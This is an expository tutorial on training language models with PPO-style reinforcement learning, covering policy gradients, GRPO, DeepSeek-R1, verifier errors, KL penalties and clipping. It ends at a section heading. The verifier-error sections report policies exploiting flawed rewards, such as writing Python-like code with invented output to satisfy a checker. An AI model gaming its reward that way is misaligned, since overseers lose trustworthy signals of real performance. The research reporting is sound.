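# Training language models to reason with PPO-style reinforcement learning

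## How a language model is trained by reinforcement on its own solutions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Reinforcement learning scores the outcomes of a system's actions and makes the better-scoring actions more probable. When the goal is to improve reasoning, the model generates many solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each final answer. An update then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make tokens from solutions that did better than expected more probable, and tokens from the others less probable.

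Most systems of this kind change the weights with a rule from proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call PPO the de facto standard for reinforcement learning on language models, though they want to replace its central mechanism.

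### One small problem, token by token

A solution to 17 × 24 might split the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two to get 408.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or *state*. A language model already has this form. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far, and the action as the next token. The move to the next state involves no chance, because the new token is simply appended to the text. The episode ends when the model generates an end marker, and in most language tasks the only reward arrives then. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a coarser description that treats the whole response to a prompt as a single action. The two descriptions lead to different ways of assigning credit within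 a response.

One complete response sampled during training is a *rollout*. The *verifier* is the program that returns its reward. For 17 × 24, it extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek scored mathematics problems this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This check ignores the steps, so a rollout that reached 408 through two mistakes that cancelled out would also earn 1.

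The *value* of a state is the expected reward from that state under the current policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the probability of ending up correct. Suppose the policy always gets 17 × 20 right, but writes 68 for 17 × 4 in only a quarter of its attempts and a wrong number in the rest. Suppose also that it makes no other mistakes and that each number is one token. The value is 0.25 from the prompt until the policy writes the token after "17 × 4 =". It then rises to 1 if that token is 68, or falls to 0 if it is a wrong number such as 58.

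The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ there. Writing 68 has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and writing 58 has one of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Every other token in the solution has an advantage of zero, because nothing hangs on it.

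The exact advantages aren't known during a real run, so training has to estimate them from samples, usually by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward a rollout earned. The baseline can come from a value model (often called the critic), a second network that predicts success from a partial response, or from the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same prompt. If one of four rollouts on 17 × 24 is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so every token in the correct rollout gets 0.75 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. These estimates are cruder than the exact advantages. The correct step 17 × 20 = 340 is pushed up by 0.75 once and down by 0.25 three times. Those pushes cancel, as they should, but only because all four rollouts contain that step word for word. Real rollouts differ in wording from early on, so the cancelling takes many samples.

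The estimated advantages enter the update through a formula that Schulman and colleagues give as the most common form of the policy gradient:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token it sampled at position $t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ sets the size and sign of each token's contribution, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages the contributions over all $N$ tokens in the batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this gradient as "easy to write down, but hard to estimate with low variance". The baseline reduces that variance without changing the average direction of the update. When tokens are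 sampled from the policy, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, because some probabilities can rise only if others fall. Multiplying these gradients by a fixed number therefore still gives an average of zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* points out that this argument requires a baseline that does not depend on the particular response. Once the policy gets 17 × 24 right every time, an accurate baseline is 1, every advantage is 0, and the problem no longer contributes to the gradient.

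All of this assumes that the rollouts are *on-policy*, meaning that the policy being updated generated them. Suppose instead that an older version generated them when it wrote 68 a quarter of the time, and the current version writes 68 half the time. Then the mix of samples and the baseline of 0.25 are both out of date. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) uses a strictly on-policy form of PPO that collects fresh data before every optimisation step. Most large runs use somewhat stale data because generating text is slow.

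### How this differs from imitating written solutions

Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model to solve problems, raises the probability of each token in a written solution, such as one to 17 × 24. DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts this method and reinforcement learning into one formula, in which they differ in where the text comes from and what multiplies each token's gradient. The policy gradient becomes supervised fine-tuning if the policy's own samples are replaced with text that people selected and the multiplier is 1 for every token.

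Fine-tuning on a correct solution lowers the probability of 58 only as a side effect of raising that of 68, and only in the exact context of that solution. Reinforcement lowers the probability of whatever mistakes the policy makes, in the contexts where it makes them. It also requires far less human work, because people supply only the answer, 408, and not a worked solution. But the policy must produce 408 itself before reinforcement can make that answer more likely. If it never does, every reward is 0, an accurate baseline is also 0, and there is nothing to learn from, whereas the policy could still learn from a written solution.

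An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* concerns the first difference, the source of the text. It fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, sampled either from the initial model or from the current model during training. The two versions did about equally well early on, but the one with fresh samples later did clearly better on both benchmarks. This fits the idea that samples become less useful as the policy moves away from the model that produced them.

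In the usual procedure, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human solutions can hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the reflection and checking that help in reaching an answer. DeepSeek tested this by training one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. It solved problems well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model DeepSeek went back to fine-tuning on thousands of curated examples before the reinforcement. R1-Zero still learned partly by imitation, because its base model had been trained to predict web text, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

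### Once round the loop

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, reduce the training to a cycle of generation, assessment and training. With the estimation of advantages as a step of its own, it runs like this:

1. **Sample.** The current policy generates several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, 17 × 24 among them.
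2. **Score.** The verifier returns 1 for each rollout that ends in 408 and 0 for each of the others.
3. **Estimate advantages.** A value model or a group average supplies the baseline, and each token gets its number.
4. **Update.** The optimiser changes the policy's weights along the policy gradient, within limits on how far each token's probability is worth moving. If there is a value model, it also trains on the new rewards.
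5. **Repeat**, with the updated policy generating the next rollouts.

The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 10,400 updates, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. The total was about 5.3 million solutions. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them at random into 16 batches and made one update on each, so by the last batch it had already updated the policy 15 times since generating the rollouts. The version that generated the rollouts is the *behaviour policy*. PPO uses clipping to deal with the gap between this version and the one under training. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio between its new and old probability has left a set range.

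A standard PPO set-up keeps four large networks, according to Besta and colleagues: the policy, a value model, a reward model that scores responses, and a frozen reference copy of the policy used to penalise drift. Reasoning runs often use fewer. A checking program, or verifier, replaces the reward model, a group average can replace the value model, and some runs drop the drift penalty and with it the reference copy. A run that makes all three changes needs only the policy network and the verifier. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty to zero, both for simplicity and to encourage exploration.

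### From trust regions to reasoning models

This line of work began with the question of how far to move a policy on one batch of data. Advantages measured under the old policy are a good guide only for policies close to it. Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that a new policy's performance is at least the value predicted from the old policy's data, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. Maximising this lower bound at every step never makes the policy worse, provided the advantages are exact. But the theoretical penalty makes the steps tiny, so their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), instead maximises the predicted gain under a cap on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. TRPO lacks the strict guarantee, but performance still tended to improve steadily in their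 experiments.

TRPO was complicated, and it did not work with some common network designs, such as those in which the policy and value function share weights. The 2017 PPO paper replaced the cap with clipping, which needs only ordinary gradient steps and, according to the paper, a few changed lines in a standard implementation. Clipping also let a run make several passes over each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large updates.

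PPO became widely used in language models as a way to train them on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers, trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of its outputs, and then used PPO to raise the reward model's score. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the reward was an imprecise estimate of the labellers' preferences, and the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, to keep the policy from over-optimising that estimate.

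Answers that can be checked gave training a more reliable target. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* presented o1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. OpenAI credited "large-scale reinforcement learning" but named no algorithm, so o1 is evidence for reinforcement learning in general more than for PPO.

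*DeepSeek-R1* made the method public. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for a correct answer and a prescribed format, and its accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs. Responses grew longer during training, and both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in the run, so some of the gain came from allowing longer responses. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

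### Two things called PPO

R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced a year earlier. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the value model with a baseline taken from a group of responses. Writers differ on whether the name PPO covers GRPO.

In the 2017 paper, the name PPO could refer to the clipped objective or to the complete algorithm, "PPO, Actor-Critic Style", in which a learned value function helps to estimate the advantages. Work on robots and video games usually used the two together. Qi and colleagues use the name for the clipped loss however the advantages are estimated, and so count GRPO as a variant of PPO. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls GRPO "PPO-inspired" and says it differs from PPO in having no value function. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the name more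 loosely, for the outer cycle of collecting data, estimating advantages and optimising, in which the clipped objective is only the most familiar objective to use.

The ambiguity makes compatible findings look contradictory. Yuan and colleagues describe PPO's collapse on long reasoning, but they mean the recipe with a value model, and they attribute the collapse to that model. When Qi and colleagues call PPO the standard algorithm, they are referring to the clipped update, which runs without a value model also use. The full recipe is still used. Besta and colleagues describe training without a value model as common in recent reasoning systems, mainly because it saves memory, but they still treat training with one as a viable option. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, pairs its policy with a separate value model of the same size, 122 billion parameters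 each.

The following sections cover both the rule for changing the policy, which we call "the clipped update" regardless of what supplies the advantages, and the full recipe, which we call "PPO with a value model".

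## Choosing the starting model, the problems and the reward

Before reinforcement learning begins, a team chooses a starting model, a set of problems and a way to score the answers. Whether or not training uses a value model, these choices determine which solutions the policy can find and which of them earn a reward.

### Base model or fine-tuned model

A run can start from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, or from one that has also gone through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. Fine-tuning first is the dominant approach, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), mainly because it can supply the correct solutions that reinforcement needs. For problems its model could not solve, *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, showed the model the reference query and asked for reasoning that led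 to it. It kept only reasoning that ended in a query that ran correctly and did not reveal the hint. Reinforcement worked substantially better after fine-tuning on these examples and on the model's own solutions to easier problems.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared the options under controlled conditions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during training. From these they ran reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning alone matched fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning once the model had seen 10 billion tokens. On the harder competition problems of MATH, it scored lower at every checkpoint. Fine-tuning lowered scores on six non-mathematical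 benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning alone left them almost unchanged.

Fine-tuning on poor examples before reinforcement learning can make a model worse. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), which trains a model to reason about videos, scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4 on three benchmarks with reinforcement learning alone, but only 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5 when fine-tuning came first. The paper attributes the lower scores to low-quality reasoning traces. The starting model also matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on vision-language models in which fine-tuning helped reinforcement learning mainly when the base model was weak.

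The model that scores highest after fine-tuning is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama models, accuracy after fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model's fine-tuned score kept rising for up to four passes over the same examples, but its final score, after reinforcement learning, stopped improving beyond two passes. Fine-tuning on only the shortest solutions brought quick gains but a lower final score. *PriFT* (2026) similarly reports that an alternative fine-tuning method produced a stronger checkpoint that then gained less from reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that heavy fine-tuning narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

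### Predicting the result from pass@k

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, takes this range into account. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models in many different ways, trained each version with GRPO, and checked which measure best predicted the final ranking. Pass@64 before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with final accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1. They left Qwen3 out of this test because its final scores hardly differed however they fine-tuned it.

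Bansal and colleagues found a related pattern in base models that had no fine-tuning. They measured pass@k on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning, with k set to 1, 8 and 32. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, though the paper describes the relation only as "generally monotonically increasing" and gives no correlation coefficient. In the runs that worked, even a weak checkpoint with 4 billion tokens of pre-training improved from about 2% to about 18% pass@1 on GSM8K. With other random seeds, some early checkpoints failed to improve.

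This result predicts a model's final score better than its gain. If reinforcement learning added ten points to every model, those that started higher would still finish higher. A 4-billion-parameter model in the same study started and finished higher on MATH than the 1-billion-parameter one, but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain. The test by Kang and colleagues is more demanding because pass@64 had to rank versions of the same model better than pass@1 did.

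### Problems within reach

If the policy always or never solves a problem, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Problems close to either extreme are nearly as useless. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no correct solution, and these groups give no gradient because their rewards are identical.

Teams therefore sample a model several times on each problem and select problems by *pass rate*, the share of correct responses. Bansal and colleagues took 64 responses per problem and called a problem easy if at least 16 were correct and hard if at most 8 were. They trained on 10,000 problems of each kind, with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem. Both settings eventually reached similar accuracy, but 5 rollouts needed far less computation, particularly on the hard set, so sampling more heavily is an inefficient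 way to make up for problems that are too hard.

The same filter can select problems for fine-tuning. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Light-R1 project began with a million mathematics problems and kept about 76,000 on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a low pass rate. For a second stage, it kept about 3,000 that a 32-billion-parameter model still tended to fail and that DeepSeek-R1 solved on some attempts but not others.

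Pass rates go out of date as the policy improves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by filtering during the run. It drops every group whose rewards are all the same, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier error.

### What DeepSeek-R1 trained on

The need for checkable answers limits which problems can be used for training. The problem set described in *DeepSeek-R1* leaves out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

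| Type | Problems | Content | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions | Match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Programs to write or repair | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple choice, mostly chemistry and biology | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain-teasers, ciphers, puzzles, questions built from programs | Automatic check |
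| General | 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Writing, factual questions, role-play | Two learned reward models |

These counts come from the paper's text, while its summary table gives 17,000 for all code and 66,000 for all general prompts. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Responses could run to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. The accuracy and format scores counted equally towards the reward. A format score can be misleading. In one failed run by Bansal and colleagues, the reward on held-out problems rose to only 10%, all of it for correct formatting.

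DeepSeek made the curated examples for fine-tuning the released R1 from solutions sampled from R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. It kept the correct and readable solutions and used human annotators and another language model to rewrite them in a conversational style. To stop R1 mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. A second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps at a temperature of 0.7. DeepSeek added the general prompts and their learned rewards only for the last 400 steps, because longer training on those rewards could lead the policy to exploit them.

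### Three ways to check a response

An answer-matching verifier must recognise the same answer in different forms. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), a rule library such as Math-Verify contains code to extract the final answer, parse it, convert it to a standard form, allow a numerical tolerance and test whether two expressions are equivalent. These rules let 408, 408.0 and 400 + 8 all earn the reward for 17 × 24. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends making a task checkable by program wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run.

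Code verifiers run the submitted program on test cases, which must catch wrong programs without failing correct ones. For several thousand contest problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that incorrect submissions failed.

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, a team can write a *rubric*, a list of things a good response should contain, and use a language model to judge which items a response satisfies. The rubric may leave out something important, which adds a second source of error. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a strong judge, but judges without the rubric still preferred the base model's responses to the trained policy's on 78.4% of prompts.

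### What verifier errors do to the signal

A *false acceptance* rewards a wrong response, and a *false rejection* withholds the reward from a correct one. Suppose that the policy gets 17 × 24 right a quarter of the time, and that the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct rollout then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The average reward is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, so the average advantages are

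$$0.8 - 0.275 = 0.525 \quad\text{(correct)}, \qquad 0.1 - 0.275 = -0.175 \quad\text{(wrong)}.$$

With a perfect verifier they would be 0.75 and −0.25. The verifier's errors shrink both to 70% of those values, because 1 minus the sum of the two error rates is 0.7. Gupta and Joshi give this as a general rule for random errors when the baseline is the average reward. The update still points in the right direction on average, but it is weaker and noisier. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, the same verifier would give 86% of its rewards to wrong answers.

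The next table applies the rule to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from Cai et al., El Mansouri et al. and Mahmoud et al. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Verifier and test | False acceptances | False rejections | Signal left if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
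| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

A panel of stronger models provided the reference judgments for the rubrics. Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and how often they do so depends heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites of correct answers. Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger test suite rejected, although on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong.

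A method called TinyV uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the responses that the rules reject, in case some are correct. This improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. The paper does not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

Policies can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Lv and colleagues, also in that review, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Under the rule, the remaining signal in that case is 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though the rule gives a signal of 0.4 and predicts slower learning rather than collapse. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

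Real verifiers also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose a faulty check compares only the last digit of the answer. It rejects most wrong answers, but it gives full reward whenever the policy writes 58 for 17 × 4 and arrives at 398 instead of 408. Training then doesn't favor the correct 68 over 58.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of this kind to an exact checker for sums of decimals. Random errors mostly just delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in one common format. When the checker accepted nearly correct answers, progress stalled because almost every rollout earned the reward by about step 50. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The initial false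 acceptance rate did not predict which outcome would follow.

A repeated error does less damage if the policy cannot learn to trigger it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring faults in MBPP's tests. The faults inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change. Measuring a verifier's error rate is therefore a useful first check, but it matters more whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce.

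### The penalty for drifting

The penalty for drifting from the reference model is based on the KL divergence between that model's token probabilities and the policy's, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

PPO for human preferences usually puts the penalty in the reward for each token:

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the score of the finished response at the last token and zero before that, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds a penalty to the loss, which the optimiser minimises:

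$$\beta\,(\rho_t - \log \rho_t - 1), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The expression in brackets is zero when both models assign the sampled token the same probability and positive otherwise. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence.

The placement of the penalty matters for long responses because the policy maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose β is 0.001 and the divergence averages 0.1 per token. If the penalty is in the reward, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 in total, while one of 10,000 tokens loses 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer. The return for an early token includes all the later penalties, so the policy has an incentive to stop sooner. If the penalty is in the loss, the term at each position acts only on the probabilities at that position. *DeepSeek-R1* makes this argument cautiously,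 writing that PPO's placement "may implicitly penalize the length of the response".

DeepSeek expected the policy to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, so it used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore restrained drift since the last replacement but set no fixed limit on the total distance from the starting model. Other runs, such as the one in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, drop the penalty.

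Verifier error is another reason to keep the KL penalty small. If errors shrink the reward signal to 70% and β stays the same, the penalty counts for about 1.4 times as much relative to the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which training with a KL penalty settles at a level that depends on the verifier's error rates, so training for longer may not close the gap left by those errors. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge, because the penalty then also helps keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect score, as it did for InstructGPT.

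## Computing the clipped policy update

Once the verifier has scored the rollouts, the optimiser needs a gradient that turns the scores into changes to the weights. For a prompt $x$, the aim is to maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response $y$. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes that response, and $R(y)$ is its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. There are far too many responses to add up. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over responses sampled from the policy:

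$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last step works because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum.

Now subtract from the reward a baseline $b(s_t)$ that depends only on the text before the token. The average of the subtracted term over all possible next tokens is

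$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected gradient therefore stays the same.

The policy from the first section writes 68 for 17 × 4 with probability 0.25. If we treat all wrong answers as one token and let a single parameter $z$ set the probability of 68 through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is 0.75 for 68 and −0.25 for a wrong answer. Without a baseline, a correct rollout contributes 0.75 and a wrong one contributes 0, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct rollout contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

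### The probability ratio

This derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. In most runs, however, one batch of rollouts serves several updates. After the first update, the policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the behaviour policy, written $\mu$. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sampled token by its *probability ratio*:

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

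If the behaviour policy wrote the correct answer, 68, a quarter of the time and the updated policy writes it half the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for 68 and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for the wrong numbers. Among four rollouts with one 68, the correct one has a weight of 2 and the three wrong ones have a combined weight of 2, which matches the updated policy's even split between correct and wrong answers.

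The objective becomes the average of $w_t\hat A_t$, where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. Its gradient for one token is $w_t\hat A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is the ordinary policy gradient when the ratio $w_t$ is 1. Nothing in this objective stops the optimiser from raising the ratio indefinitely when the advantage is positive.

### The PPO objective

PPO maximises a clipped version instead:

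$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\Big(w_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\big(w_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is the clip range, often 0.2. The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. The advantages stay fixed during the update.

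Take a token whose probability was 0.20 under the behaviour policy. With a clip range of 0.2, its limits are 0.16 and 0.24.

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.3 | +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Zero |
| 0.26 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Raises the probability |
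| 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | Zero |

When the probability is 0.26 and the advantage is positive, the minimum is the clipped term, which stays at 0.60 however far the probability rises, so the gradient is zero. When the advantage is negative, the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient still lowers the probability. If the objective used only the clipped term, it would not correct a token whose probability had risen by mistake.

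*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as a mask that multiplies a token's gradient by 0 or 1. The mask is 0 only if the ratio is outside the range and the advantage would push it further out. Most alternatives to PPO's rule change one of these two conditions or the weight on the unmasked tokens.

Even with clipping, a token's probability ratio can move outside the clipping range. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, apart from small differences between the training and generation software, so clipping has almost no effect and a large step can push ratios out of the range. Tokens also share the model's weights, so gradients from other tokens can keep changing a token's ratio even when its own gradient is zero.

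Clipping made a large difference in the 2017 PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on the policy update across seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. A clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. The best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With no clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

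### The bound behind the clipping

The 2015 guarantee for trust regions covers tasks that discount later rewards. Language-model training usually has no discount, which makes the penalty in that guarantee infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t (w_t-1)\Big]\ -\ 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

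The left side is the improvement in expected reward. The first term on the right is the gain predicted from the old rollouts. It has the same expected gradient as the unclipped objective (summed over tokens) when the advantage is the reward minus a baseline for the prompt. In the penalty, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any state. *Total variation divergence* is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals the total probability that moves from some tokens to others.

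The penalty is needed because the predicted gain adds up the changes at each token, whereas the probability of a whole response changes by the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, adding the changes gives a response twice as probable as before, but it is 2.7 times as probable.

The bound is too loose to set a clip range. With rewards of 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, keeping the penalty below 0.1 would require a $D_{\max}$ of about 0.0002. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose penalty is $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the divergences along a response. If the two policies differed at only one position, by 0.01, this penalty would be 0.04, compared with about 200 under the first bound. Both bounds support limiting the divergence, but neither gives a usable limit.

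The total variation divergence in a state equals half the average of $|w_t-1|$ over tokens sampled from the behaviour policy. PPO's clipping tests $|w_t-1|$ only for the sampled token, so it relies on a single-sample estimate of the divergence. The divergence could not exceed 0.1 if the ratio of every token in the vocabulary stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, but PPO doesn't check the tokens it didn't sample, so it can't guarantee this bound.

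### Rare tokens and likely tokens

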